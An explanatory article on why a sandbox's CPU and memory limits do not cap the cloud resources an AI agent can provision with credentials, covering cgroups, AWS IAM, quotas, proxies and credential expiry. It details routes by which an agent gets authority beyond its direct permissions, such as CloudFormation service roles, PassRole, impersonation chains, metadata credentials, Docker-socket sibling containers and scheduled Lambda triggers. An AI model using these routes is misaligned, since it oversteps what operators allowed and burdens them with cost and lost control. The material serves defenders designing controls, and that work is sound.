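# Why a sandbox's resource limits do not cap what an AI agent can provision with its credentials

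## The sandbox, the credential and the cloud account

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, such as a command line. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, an environment that isolates the agent's programs from the rest of the computer. One common kind is the container, and whoever runs it can cap its processor time and memory. Many agents also hold credentials for a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing over the internet. A credential is a key, token or temporary session that the provider accepts as proof of the requester's identity. With one, an agent can order machines far larger than its container, and the container's limits do not apply to them.

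An agent that looks after a company's test systems might run in a container with 2 virtual processor cores (vCPUs) and 4 GiB of memory. It also has a credential that lets it start virtual machines in the company's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. A virtual machine is a share of a physical server that behaves like a complete computer. If the agent starts one m5.2xlarge, an ordinary AWS model with 8 vCPUs and 32 GiB of memory, it gets four times the vCPUs and eight times the memory of its own container.

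The container's limits work on the machine where they apply. A container is a set of ordinary processes (running programs) that the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, separates from everything else on the host. The kernel limits them with control groups, which *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) describes as a way to arrange processes in a tree and distribute resources along it. Every process belongs to exactly one group, and a new process starts in the group of the process that created it, so a program cannot get around its limit by starting more processes. To enforce the agent's limit of 2 vCPUs, the kernel lets the group use at most 200,000 microseconds of processor time in each period of 100,000 microseconds. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, the kernel slows down a container that reaches its processor limit and may kill one that uses too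 much memory.

### How clouds divide up resources

The basic unit at AWS is the account, which contains the machines, databases and storage that people create in it. The account's owner pays for them. A small firm may have one account, while a large firm may have hundreds, with separate accounts for each team or for testing and production. Google Cloud uses projects for much the same purpose, but the customer links each project to a billing account, which can cover several projects. Microsoft's nearest equivalent is the subscription.

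A region is a group of data centres in one area, such as Northern Virginia or Frankfurt, and a single account can have machines in many regions at once. Quotas are the limits that a provider or platform sets on how much of a resource may exist or run. AWS sets its default quotas separately for each region, according to its *Amazon EC2 service quotas* (EC2 is the AWS service that rents out virtual machines), and customers must also request increases separately for each region.

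Namespaces come from Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs containers across a group of machines, or cluster. A namespace is a named part of one cluster, and an administrator can attach a quota to it. A Kubernetes credential might let its holder start containers in one namespace but give no access to another. Processor figures can be compared between Kubernetes and the cloud, since West Chester University's course notes *Resource Management* equate one Kubernetes CPU with one vCPU.

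A credential's scope is the set of accounts, projects, regions or namespaces where it works, and a quota's scope is the set across which it limits usage. The two scopes can differ: a credential may work in ten regions while each quota limits the number of machines in only one.

### One request, from the container to the data centre

Suppose the agent wants to try out a piece of software on a bigger machine. It enters one line, in which the dots stand for the identifier of a disk image:

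`aws ec2 run-instances --image-id ami-... --instance-type m5.2xlarge --count 1`

AWS's *run-instances* explains that this command launches a given number of machines, which AWS calls instances. The command fills in many of the settings that the user leaves out, including a default network for them. Changing the number at the end to 20 would request 20 machines and make the command only one character longer.

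The command-line tool turns the line into a message to the cloud API, the interface through which programs request that a provider create, change or delete resources. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compares this interface to the system calls through which programs request services from an operating system. A customer can use the command line, a programming library, a configuration file or a web page, but all of them act on the cloud through API calls. Removing the command-line tool from the container would therefore not stop the agent from starting machines, because it could call the API with a few lines of Python.

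The tool signs the message before sending it. The agent doesn't need to know how signing works because, according to AWS's instructions for programmers, the tool authenticates requests with whatever access keys the user has given it. AWS explains in its description of the procedure that the tool uses the secret key to derive a signing key that is valid for one service, in one region, on one day. The tool then uses the signing key to compute a signature from the contents of the request, and sends the signature with the request but not the secret key. AWS repeats the calculation and rejects the request if the two signatures differ. In most cases it also rejects a request that arrives more than five minutes after its time stamp.

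AWS uses the signature to identify which principal is making the request. A principal is the user, service account or role to which the provider attributes a request. People and programs can take on a role temporarily. A principal need not correspond to one agent. If a developer lends an agent a personal credential, AWS attributes the agent's requests to the developer, and if three agents share a role, they all appear as that role. AWS is trying to change this. According to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), AWS previewed a service on 1 December 2026 that gives every agent its own identity, but had not yet explained how these identities would fit with the roles that customers already use.

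Next, AWS checks whether the principal has permission to request this operation directly. AWS's *How IAM works* describes the procedure, which is carried out by the Identity and Access Management (IAM) service. IAM denies requests by default. A policy must allow the operation, and a single policy that denies it is enough to stop it. If the company has set wider rules for its accounts, those must allow the operation too.

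AWS decides whether to allow a request based on the operation, the resource, the principal and its policies, and context such as the time and the IP address the request came from. It does not consider the size of the sender's computer, so a request from a container with 2 vCPUs gets the same answer as the same request from a server with 200.

Even a principal with permission can provision only as much as the quota allows. For ordinary virtual machines, AWS counts the vCPUs of all the machines running in one account and one region, whoever started them. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in the edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, lists a default quota of 5 vCPUs for standard machines, which is too few for even the single m5.2xlarge in the example. The default is zero for the families with graphics processors, which people use to train AI models. Companies that use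 the cloud heavily get these quotas raised, and the same manual gives an example of 256 vCPUs, enough for 32 machines of the agent's chosen type. If the company in the example has that quota and nothing else running, the agent's request easily fits within it. If the quota were already full, the request would fail with an error such as "InstanceLimitExceeded", which AWS's *How do I troubleshoot InstanceLimitExceeded errors* attributes to the limit on running machines in a region.

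AWS now starts the machine in one of its own data centres. The machine is "pending" at first and changes to "running" after a few minutes, according to AWS's *Launch, list, and terminate Amazon EC2 instances*. From then on the account owner pays by the second, with a one-minute minimum. AWS warns users of the command-line tool that idle time costs the same as busy time.

The command used a little memory and processor time in the container, and the kernel counted both against the agent's limits. It could not count the resources used by the new machine, because that machine's processes run under a different kernel. If the container crashes or someone deletes it, the machine in the data centre keeps running until a person or a program stops it.

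### Why agents hold such credentials

A company could avoid all this by giving the agent no credential, but that would rule out a good deal of useful work. An agent that sets up test systems has to create the machines they run on, and an agent that deploys a new version of an application needs access to the application's servers. Training a model takes graphics processors that the container does not have. A data-processing job may have to read several terabytes, which will not fit in 4 GiB of memory. In each case the agent's own container only has to run short commands and read the output, for which 2 vCPUs are plenty, so it is sensible to combine a small container with a powerful credential.

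Yang and colleagues argue that cloud work suits agents because the tasks are repetitive and highly structured, and because providers publish thorough documentation and offer interfaces made for programs. They add that it is easier to check whether a machine exists and has the right settings than whether a large program is correct. They built four simple agents for Microsoft's Azure cloud and gave them three provisioning tasks: create one virtual machine, create three on the same network, and connect three to a load balancer (a device that spreads traffic among them). They ran each task eight times with different prompts. The agent that used the command line succeeded every time and needed 1.6 steps on average, while an agent that clicked through the web pages succeeded a third of the time and needed 46.

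Those agents ran on GPT-4 and related models, which are now several generations old. The study is small, and the command-line agent's success rate fell to 67% when it had to change existing machines. Still, the study shows that language models have been able to start cloud machines for years, because doing so usually takes one correct command.

Providers have since built products around the practice. AWS (2025) previewed a server that connects AI assistants to more than 15,000 of its API operations, and listed launching EC2 machines as an example task. When the server went on general release in May 2026, AWS (2026) announced that coding agents could call any AWS API through a single tool. The server is free, but the customer pays for the resources the agents use. The calls run on the customer's existing IAM credentials, according to *AWS MCP Server Hits General Availability*, an article on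 the trade site Techstrong. A month later, AWS (2026) let agents switch between accounts and roles within one session. Before that, a developer had to stop the agent and change the credentials by hand, which was inconvenient but meant that someone noticed each time the agent moved to another account.

Other firms are selling agents for the same work. In November 2026 Pulumi (2026), whose software lets engineers describe cloud infrastructure as code, introduced agents that customers can assign to infrastructure tasks and continuing duties. *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told the company's annual conference that December that the agent is "an important new customer". The consultant Tobias Schmidt was more cautious. "We are all handing agents cloud credentials right now," he wrote, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials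 Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, and he advised putting the guardrails in place before granting the autonomy. The same article covers an agent whose machines cost its operator a $6,531 card charge within about a day.

Which guardrails would work depends on two questions. The first is how much of each resource the agent can cause to exist at once, by any route open to it. This maximum is the agent's effective resource boundary, and the sandbox's limits of 2 vCPUs and 4 GiB do not set it. The 256 vCPUs in the example are only a first guess at the boundary, since they cover one type of resource in one region.

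The other question is how to match a limit on quantity to the credential. In scope alignment, a binding limit covers everything one agent's credentials can create, and nobody else's resources. The company's quota does not meet the second condition. If the agent starts 32 machines, the quota stops it from starting another, but it also stops every engineer who shares the account from starting a standard machine in that region.

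## What a container limit counts

A container limit counts the resource use that the kernel attributes to processes in the container's control group. The kernel measures processor time by adding up the microseconds those processes spend running. It counts each area of memory toward the group whose process first used it, until the memory is freed. According to Heo, the memory total includes programs' own data, cached files, some of the kernel's internal records and network connection buffers. A separate limit caps the number of tasks, because a program that keeps copying itself can use up the host's task numbers before it runs short of memory.

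A control group can contain smaller groups, and its totals include theirs. If the agent may create groups inside its container, it can divide its 2 vCPUs and 4 GiB among them, but Heo writes that "nothing can escape the resource restrictions imposed by the parent". The agent also can't move a process out of its container's control group. A container started inside its own would share the same 2 vCPUs.

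The accounting has gaps. When a program writes to a file, the kernel often sends the data to disk later, and on some file systems it attributes that traffic to the root of the tree instead of the program's group. In *Houdini's Escape*, Gao, Gu and colleagues (2019) found that the kernel does not always account consistently for work that a container causes. In *TORPEDO*, McDonough, Gao and colleagues describe workloads that the kernel doesn't charge properly and that slow other containers on the same host. Such work still runs on the host, so it can't use more resources than the host has.

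A container limit doesn't count work done on another computer. Suppose the command that orders machines from AWS uses one second of the container's processor time. One m5.2xlarge running for an hour supplies 28,800 vCPU-seconds, and 20 supply 576,000, but the container's recorded usage is about one second in both cases.

Agents already use remote computing in this way whenever they consult a hosted model. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the resources that the coding agent Claude Code used inside its containers during software-engineering tasks. In 33 of the runs, the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5 over the internet, and its containers used an average of 13.2% of one processor core. Some of that went to reading the model's replies and keeping track of the conversation. The model ran on other servers, so the containers' figures exclude its computation.

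### Protection domains and resource principals

Researchers met a related problem on web servers in the 1990s. Banga, Druschel and Mogul (1999), in *Resource Containers*, pointed out that operating systems used the process for two different jobs. A process was a protection domain, which means that the system isolated it from other programs. It was also a resource principal, the unit to which the system charged processor time and memory. (A cloud principal, by contrast, is the identity behind a request, and need not be the unit that pays.)

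The 1999 paper "Resource Containers" argued that the boundary that keeps programs from harming each other may not match the piece of work whose resource use someone wants to control. One server process might handle thousands of connections, and its owner might want to give paying customers priority, but the operating system saw a single process and could not divide resources among its connections. A single piece of work could also run in two processes, because a server would often pass a request to a separate program so that a crash there would not bring down the server.

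Banga and colleagues sent a web server requests for pages that a separate program had to generate, each of which took about 2 seconds of processor time. With four of these requests running at once, the main server process got only 40% of the processor and delivered ordinary pages at 44% of its maximum rate. This happened because the operating system shared the processor among processes, and each of these requests started a new process.

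Their remedy was the "resource container", an account to which the system charges all the resources used for one activity. Despite the name, it does not isolate anything. A server opens one for each connection. If the server hands the request to another program, it also hands over the resource container, so that program's work is charged to the same account. This added very little overhead. Creating a resource container took 2.36 microseconds, compared with 338 microseconds of processor time for a simple page request.

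Google engineers began developing Linux control groups later, in 2006–07, as "process containers" and then renamed them to avoid confusion with other kinds of container, according to Kerrisk's *An introduction to control groups (cgroups) v1* (2019). A control group counts the resource use of many processes together, which solves part of the problem. But a process passes its group membership only to the processes it creates. If it sends a request to a program already running elsewhere, the resources that program uses are not counted toward the requester's group. An administrator can move that program into another group, but Heo discourages doing so often, and the memory it already uses still counts toward the old group.

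For the agent in the example, the container is the protection domain, and its control group is the resource principal for local work. For the virtual machines, the resource principal is the company's AWS account, which is also billed for the engineers' machines. Neither principal matches what the company would like to limit, which is all the resource use this one agent causes. In a system like the one Banga and colleagues designed, the agent's own resource account would accompany its request, and AWS would charge the new machine to that account. The actual request has a signature that identifies the sender but does not show how much of the container's allowance is left.

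Later work by Reumann, Mehra and colleagues went partway in this direction. It gave each service on a server its own resource budget and reduced interference between services that share a database. But this required changing the server's operating system, and the company in the example can't change how AWS tracks resource use.

### Local cases

Even without a cloud provider, an agent can use more resources than its container's limits allow if it can ask a program outside the container to start work on its behalf.

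Docker runs containers through a background service on the host, which receives requests through a special file called the Docker socket. Coding agents often need to build and run containers, so a developer might make the host's socket available inside the agent's container. When the agent requests a new container, the host's service starts it alongside the agent's container rather than inside it.

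The agent's limits do not cover the sibling container. By default, the service places new containers under a parent group called "/docker" or "system.slice", according to Docker's manual page. Docker's *Resource constraints* explains that a new container has no resource limits unless someone sets them. On a host with 64 cores, an agent with 2 vCPUs could therefore start a sibling that uses all 64 if nothing else needs them. Because the agent writes the request, it can choose not to set a limit. The sibling is then limited only by the host's capacity and any limit that an administrator has set on the parent group. Even the parent group's limit may not hold, because Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that the host's socket would give the agent "full access to your environment".

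Docker's sandboxes for agents avoid this by running a second copy of the Docker service inside a small virtual machine, together with the agent. Any containers the agent starts stay in the virtual machine, so its size limits their total resource use. However, some tool servers, which are programs that give an agent extra abilities, can run on the host. If a tool server on the host starts a container, it does so through the host's Docker service, so an agent with such a tool may still be able to get a sibling container.

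In Kubernetes, the new work may run on a different machine. Kubernetes runs containers in pods, which hold one or more containers each, and a program in a pod can use a service account to make requests to the cluster. If that account is allowed to create pods, the agent can request one, and the cluster's scheduler picks a machine for it. The limits on the agent's own pod don't apply to the new one, which gets whatever limits the request specifies. The new pod may still be restricted by a quota the administrator has set for the namespace, and by the cluster's capacity. According to *CPU-Limits kill Performance* (Shetty, Shwartz and colleagues, 2025), the scheduler makes sure that the processor time reserved for all the pods on a machine fits within what the machine has.

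Amazon creates pods this way on a large scale. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system for providing sandboxes to coding agents during training. The training software holds the service account, and at peak 11,858 sandboxes existed at once. At their usual size of 2 vCPUs and 8 GiB of memory, they would total 23,716 vCPUs and about 93 TiB. This total can keep growing even when every sandbox stays within its own limits.

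A pod cap enforced by one component does not limit a program that can also send requests straight to the cluster. The system has an optional component that can cap the number of live pods, but if that component returns an error, the training software may create a pod directly, even when the cap has been reached. In one comparison, the software created pods directly for 4.3% of the sandboxes in which it graded the agents' work.

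Pods can also outlive the programs that requested them. In a stress test, 5,904 pods stayed in the cluster until a final clean-up because the programs that requested them stopped waiting after the cluster had accepted the requests. On a single host, an administrator can kill every process in a control group with one command, but this doesn't delete the pods those processes requested. Kubernetes can record that one pod owns another and delete both together. Yan and colleagues use this as a backstop, which helps with clean-up but doesn't limit how many pods can exist. They also leave service-account credentials out of the sandboxes, so the agents inside don't get the training software's power to create pods.

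Batch jobs raise the same problem. On a shared research cluster, users typically send jobs to a scheduler, which starts each one when a machine has room and gives it its own allocation of processors and memory. If a job can submit further jobs, those get their own allocations, which the first job's limit doesn't cover. If one job submits two more, and each new job does the same, the tenth round alone adds 1,024 jobs, each within its limit. To cap the total, the administrator needs a limit on the user, the project or the queue. Otherwise only the size of the cluster limits how many jobs can run at once.

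*Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) describes a small setup in which an agent in one virtual machine sends builds and tests to worker virtual machines on other computers. The first machine's limits don't cover these jobs, but each worker has its own limits, and the agent can use only the workers that someone has already set up for it. All its work therefore has to fit within the combined size of these machines. If the agent could also create workers, that total would no longer be fixed.

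### What the limits are for

Container limits mainly protect the host and the other programs on it. They still do so when an agent starts a machine in an AWS data centre, because starting that machine uses almost none of the host's resources. The problem arises when someone treats the container's size as a limit on what the agent can provision.

Shetty and colleagues recount that Linux gained its cap on processor time partly so that operators could limit customers according to what they had paid. Engineers gave them three common reasons for setting such limits today: predictable performance, protection from runaway containers, and cost control. A container limit can help control costs if all the computing happens inside containers, but it can't do so for an agent that can order more computing elsewhere.

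Shetty and colleagues doubt that processor limits control costs well even for ordinary applications, because a developer with one budget has to set a separate limit for every container. They also found that limiting one of an application's 19 pods made the application's slowest responses take five times as long. They recommend dropping processor limits where response time matters, but accept them for some other uses, such as background jobs.

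Memory is the greater concern for coding agents. Zheng and colleagues found that Claude Code used about 185 MB when it was not running tools, but that a test or an installation could raise this to between 500 MB and 2 GB. In the most extreme case, memory use reached 4,060 MB and dropped back within seconds. That peak would only just fit in the example container's 4 GiB. If many agents share a host without limits, a few simultaneous bursts could leave the others short of memory.

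Choosing a memory limit is difficult. If an operator sets it near an agent's average use, the kernel may kill the agent's processes during a burst, and the agent can lose its work and context. If the operator sets it at the peak and reserves that much for every agent, over 90% of the memory goes unused most of the time. Zheng and colleagues calculate that a host with 128 GB would have room for only 32 to 64 agents.

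Nagashima uses virtual machines to get the same kind of protection while giving agents much more freedom. The agent has full administrator rights inside its machine and can install or repair whatever it needs. The user sets the machine's memory, vCPUs and disk size from the host, which the agent can't access, so the agent can't raise them. The protection is incomplete because the system doesn't fully limit disk traffic or bandwidth, and virtual disks that grow as they fill can use up the host's storage. Nagashima's small research team has used the system in four projects and found the upkeep manageable, but hasn't yet tested how well the controls work if an attacker takes over a virtual machine completely.

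Nagashima does not expect the virtual machine's limits to control what the agent uses elsewhere. A hosted model "shifts computation elsewhere", and the user has to set limits on it separately with the provider. The credentials inside the virtual machine must not allow the agent to change those limits. Deleting the machine doesn't cancel its credentials, so after a suspected break-in the user also has to revoke them with each provider.

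## What a credential lets an agent create

The agent in the example can get other programs and services to act for it, so the list of operations that its credential allows can leave out most of what it can bring about. An administrator would probably start with that list to find out what the agent can create.

### Permission and authority

*Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, uses "permission" for what a program may do to the things it can access directly, and "authority" for all the effects it can cause, including through other programs. In the paper's example, Alice may read a certain file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file but still lacks permission. This breaks no rule, since Alice may read the file and write to Bob.

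A cloud credential's permissions are the operations its principal may request directly, and its authority is everything the principal can bring about, directly or indirectly.

CloudFormation is an AWS service that builds a group of resources, called a stack, from a template. By default it uses the permissions of whoever requests a change, but a company can give a stack its own role. According to AWS's *CloudFormation service role*, CloudFormation then uses that role for every operation on the stack, even when the person making the request has no permission to use the role elsewhere.

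Suppose the agent's policy allows only two operations, viewing one stack and updating it, while the stack's role can start any virtual machine. AWS refuses if the agent runs the `run-instances` command itself. But if the agent adds 32 m5.2xlarge machines to the stack's template and requests an update, CloudFormation uses the stack's role to start them, and the agent gets 256 vCPUs, the company's whole quota.

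AWS presents the stack's role as a safety feature because it can restrict CloudFormation to a few operations, even when an administrator is using it. But when the role has more permissions than the person or agent using the stack, it lets them make changes through CloudFormation that their own permissions don't allow.

An administrator can estimate authority cautiously by looking only at who can access what and assuming that every program will do whatever it can. Miller and Shapiro note that this gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Considering how the programs behave gives a tighter limit. If a program rejects any update that would leave more than two machines in the stack, the agent can get only two machines that way, provided the program works. Miller and Shapiro would rely on behaviour for components that the administrator understands and use the cautious method for potential adversaries.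 The cautious method also suits agents, since instructions in a document that an agent reads may change what it does.

### Switching to another identity

An agent may be able to take on another role. On AWS, this gives it a temporary credential with the role's permissions. The agent can keep its original credential, so it can do whatever either one allows. If the role belongs to another account, the agent may be able to start machines there, where a separate quota applies.

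Google Cloud's equivalent is impersonation. A principal with the right permission on a service account can get a short-lived token for it and then use everything the account can access, according to Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication*. Impersonation can also be chained, so if account A may delegate through account B, and B may get tokens for account C, then A can get a token for C without having been granted any permission on C.

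Some permissions also allow more than their names suggest. On Google Cloud, a principal with permission to sign data as a service account can use a signed document to get an access token for that account.

### Starting a machine with its own identity

A company might attach a role to a virtual machine so that the software on it can read from storage. The software then gets temporary credentials for the role from the machine's metadata service, an address that programs on the machine can reach. An agent that starts a machine usually also chooses the software that runs on it, so if it could attach any role, it could use the most powerful role in the account by starting one small machine.

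AWS uses a separate permission, `iam:PassRole`, to control which roles a principal can pass to a service. To start a machine with a role attached, a principal needs this permission for the role as well as permission to start the machine. In an example from AWS, Alice is not allowed to use the S3 storage service, but if she can pass a role that allows S3 operations to another service, that service can carry them out for her. An administrator can prevent this by limiting which roles Alice may pass and which services may receive them. The AWS Security Blog advises against letting a principal pass every role.

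On Google Cloud, a principal needs the permission `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs` to attach a service account to a new machine. Some services previously didn't check for this permission, so users of the managed Airflow service could attach any service account in the project. Google Cloud now requires the check, but users in some organisations can still deploy these services without the permission. The risk is greater with default service accounts because Google Cloud automatically gives them the Editor role, which it describes as highly permissive.

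In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) show why a machine's identity needs its own check. The same permitted request can produce a machine with a narrow role for one task or one with a much broader identity. They treat this as part of a "post-fulfillment activation gap", in which other checks approve a purchase or request without deciding whether the agent may use what it receives.

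`PassRole` and `actAs` restrict which identity a new machine gets, but not how many machines an agent can create. An agent that may pass only a harmless role can still attach it to 32 machines. The rules apply only when someone attaches an identity, so they don't stop an agent from using a service that already has one, like the stack in the example.

An agent may not need another identity. Unit 42, the security research group at Palo Alto Networks, found that the default roles from an AWS toolkit for deploying agents gave access to resources across the whole account. AWS says that nobody should use those roles in production.

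### Creating something that creates more

An Auto Scaling group keeps a chosen number of machines running on AWS and can add more when demand rises. When a user sets one up, AWS checks the user's permissions by making a trial request that doesn't launch anything. The group then launches machines with the permissions of a role that belongs to the Auto Scaling service, according to AWS's *Control Amazon EC2 launch template usage in Auto Scaling groups*. The user doesn't need `PassRole` to set up a group with the service's default role. That role can pass roles to the machines it launches, according to AWS's *Service-linked roles for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling*.

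The first check can go out of date. A group takes the settings for its machines from a launch template, using either a fixed version or the newest one. If it uses the newest, someone may change the template after AWS has checked it. AWS warns that a user could give a machine a role this way without having permission to pass that role. Administrators can avoid the problem by requiring a fixed version.

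An agent can also set a timer that keeps creating resources. AWS Lambda runs small programs called functions when an event triggers them, and each function has its own role. According to AWS, a user doesn't need `PassRole` to create a rule that triggers an existing function, because the function's own policy controls what may trigger it. Suppose the company has a function that starts one m5.2xlarge for testing, and its policy lets the agent's rule trigger it. The agent can set the rule to run every hour with one request, without requesting a machine itself. If nobody stops the machines, they fill the quota of 256 vCPUs after 32 hours.

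A deployment pipeline can let an agent create cloud resources even if the agent has no cloud permissions. A pipeline is a set of programs that puts changes to a company's code into operation, often using a powerful cloud credential. If the company describes its infrastructure in code, the agent may only need to change the number of machines in a text file. Requiring an engineer to approve each change would reduce the agent's authority, but only if the engineer notices edits such as an increase from 2 machines to 20.

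### Issuing new keys

Some principals can create credentials or identities. On Google Cloud, a principal with the right permission, which the Editor role includes, can generate a private key for a service account. Anyone who obtains the key can access everything the account can. AWS warns in its guidance on least privilege that a principal without permission to create identities may still be able to create them through CloudFormation, if it can pass CloudFormation a role that has that permission.

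A second key for the same principal doesn't increase how many machines the agent can have at once, because both keys have the same permissions and use the same quotas. But the second key may keep working after the company cancels the first. A new identity with wider permissions is more serious because it can expand what the agent can create.

### What it means to hold a credential

An agent holds a credential if it can use the credential's authority, whether or not it can read the secret. This definition covers several arrangements that look different from inside the container.

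The simplest way to give an agent a credential is to put a key in an environment variable, a named value that the container's programs can read. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) object in *CapSeal* that an agent with such a key can both use it and reveal it. The agent might print the key in a log or send it to another server, and anyone who copies it can then order machines from outside the container. Developers also lose track of where their keys are. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security system for agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found credentials in shell start-up files, in settings files that any user could read, and in the agents' workspaces.

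An agent may still be able to get a credential after the environment variable holding one is removed. AWS's programming libraries look for credentials in several places, and *AWS SigV4 Proxy* lists environment variables, a shared file and the role of the machine a program runs on. If the container runs on an EC2 machine and can reach the machine's metadata service, the agent can use the machine's role even if nobody has given it a key. The company may have chosen that role for another program on the same machine.

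Letting the agent use a developer's own login probably takes the least effort. *MCP Proxy for AWS* signs an agent's requests with the AWS credentials already on the developer's computer, so there is nothing new to set up. But the developer's permissions may go far beyond what the task requires.

Miller and Shapiro illustrate the same problem with two Unix commands. When a user runs `cp foo.txt bar.txt` to copy a file, the program receives two names and has to open the files itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same result, but the user's shell opens the files and hands them over, so `cat` needs access to nothing else. An agent with a developer's login is like `cp` because it can act on any machine, database or account that the developer could.

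The host's role and the developer's login are both ambient authority. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses this term for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. (The paper uses "authority" more loosely than *Paradigm Regained* does, for any ability to access a resource.) For example, the one-line command that starts a machine doesn't mention a credential. The tool uses whichever one it finds, and the agent may not know whose it is.

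Miller and colleagues retell the story of a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file so that it could record charges. A user asked it to write debugging information to a file and gave the billing file's name, so the compiler used that permission to overwrite the billing file. An agent that holds a company's credential can make the same mistake if it follows instructions from a web page.

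*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes agents' usual credentials as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets" and proposes keeping keys in hardware and having a human approve individual actions. Keeping a key in hardware makes it harder to export, but only narrower permissions or a human's refusal would reduce what the agent can create.

### What a proxy changes

A company can also keep the credential outside the sandbox, as Anthropic recommends for its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent sends its requests to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that adds the credential to each request and forwards it. Docker does something similar for its agent sandboxes, which contain a placeholder instead of the real credential.

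AWS requests need more work because each signature depends on the request's contents. In NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing*, the tool in the sandbox signs the request with a placeholder, and the proxy replaces that signature with one made using the real key.

Keeping the key in a proxy, out of the agent's reach, protects it from theft. Someone who takes over the agent can't copy the key and use it elsewhere after the company has shut down the sandbox. But if the proxy signs whatever it receives, the agent can still request 20 m5.2xlarge machines through it. AWS gets a valid signature from the same principal as before, checks the same permissions and quota, and starts the machines, which have 160 vCPUs in total.

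In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 checks on their own company's product to test how well such a system hides secrets. Code in the sandbox could use a GitHub account, but they found no sign of the credential in its environment variables, in the usual files or in requests to unrelated sites. The metadata addresses for AWS and Google Cloud didn't respond, so the code couldn't use a host's role instead. The test was small, and the team did not try every way to break into the system.

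Kenney and colleagues also scored several threats by multiplying likelihood and impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5. They judged that the proxy lowered the score for users pasting secrets into prompts from 25 to 4, but the score for credentials with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. The scores are rough, but it makes sense that the proxy helps less with excess permissions, because hiding a token does not change what the provider lets someone do with it.

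Miller and Shapiro describe two kinds of go-between. A "caretaker" passes on every message until its owner switches it off, while a "filtering facet" passes on only certain messages. A proxy that signs every request is a caretaker. The company can easily switch it off, but until then the agent can provision as much as it could with the key itself. To reduce that amount, the proxy has to sign only certain requests, as a filtering facet would.

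The filter also has to read the operation in each request and its settings. *Caging the Agents* describes a proxy that limits the rate of requests, their destinations and their size. If EC2 is an approved destination, these limits would not stop one request for 20 machines, which is barely larger than a request for one. Approving only certain addresses can't separate requests to list machines from requests to launch them, because both go to the same EC2 address. Anthropic points out that an ordinary proxy can't see inside encrypted traffic, so the filter has to be a proxy that decrypts each request and encrypts it again.

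Jin and colleagues designed a broker with this kind of filter. It can restrict a web request to one method, host and path, check that the body has an approved form, and limit the number of calls. A similar filter for EC2 could accept at most ten requests, each for a single m5.2xlarge. The agent could then start at most 10 machines this way, with 80 vCPUs in total. The company would also have to block or filter requests for Auto Scaling groups, timers and stack updates, because the agent could otherwise use them to get more machines.

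Hiding the key helps because it makes the filter harder to bypass. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that checks only the requests sent through it, so an agent with its own key could bypass it. If the gateway has the only copy of the key and adds it after approving a request, a tool that bypasses the gateway has no key. This works only if the agent can't get a credential elsewhere, for example from its host.

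The proxy must also check replies. NVIDIA's proxy can sign requests to AWS's Security Token Service, which issues temporary credentials. If a proxy passes such a credential back to the sandbox, the agent can read it and use it without the proxy. Jin and colleagues avoid this by treating reusable session tokens as secrets and having their broker remove credentials from replies.

Detailed filters take a lot of work to write and maintain because AWS has so many API operations. A company can start by allowing only the few operations its agent needs. It should also narrow the credential's own permissions, as Anthropic and Kenney et al. both recommend, because those limits still apply if a request gets past the proxy.

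### When the credential expires

Many cloud credentials expire after a short time, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. Expiry stops new requests but doesn't undo earlier ones. If an agent with a one-hour credential starts 32 m5.2xlarge machines in the first five minutes, all 32 keep running after the credential expires. If nobody notices for 60 hours over a weekend, the company pays for 15,360 vCPU-hours.

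An agent needs a valid credential to stop a machine as well as to start one, so a credential that expires in the middle of a task can leave behind machines the agent meant to delete. A shorter credential lifetime makes this more likely unless something else removes the machines.

Some of these resources can keep making requests after someone cancels the agent's credential. A machine with a role can get new temporary credentials for that role, so a program that the agent left there may still act. An Auto Scaling group uses the service's role and will replace a machine that an engineer shuts down by hand. Similarly, the expiry of a payment token doesn't reverse purchases made with it, and Zhu and Wang point out that a refund can return the money for a purchased credential without cancelling the credential.

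After an incident, the company has to find what the agent created as well as cancel its keys. AWS doesn't log the passing of a role as a separate event, so an investigator has to check each new resource's record to see which role it received. A clean-up program with its own credential can delete test machines after a set time, provided it also deletes the groups, timers and stacks that would recreate them.

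## What permission rules and quotas can limit

A company that wants to limit its agent would probably start with policies and quotas, the controls it already has. AWS checks each request against a policy separately. For a quota, it keeps a running total and refuses any request that would push the total over the limit. Suppose the agent makes 33 requests for one m5.2xlarge instance each, and each instance has 8 vCPUs. If the policy allows the first request, it allows all of them, but AWS would refuse the last one because it would exceed the company's quota of 256 vCPUs.

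### Rules that judge one request

The policy below denies every machine type except the t3.micro, which has 2 vCPUs and 1 GiB of memory. It also denies every region except Frankfurt.

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "OnlySmallMachines",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Condition": { "StringNotEquals": { "ec2:InstanceType": "t3.micro" } },
      "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
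      "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "OnlyFrankfurt",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Condition": { "StringNotEquals": { "aws:RequestedRegion": "eu-central-1" } },
      "Action": "ec2:*",
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

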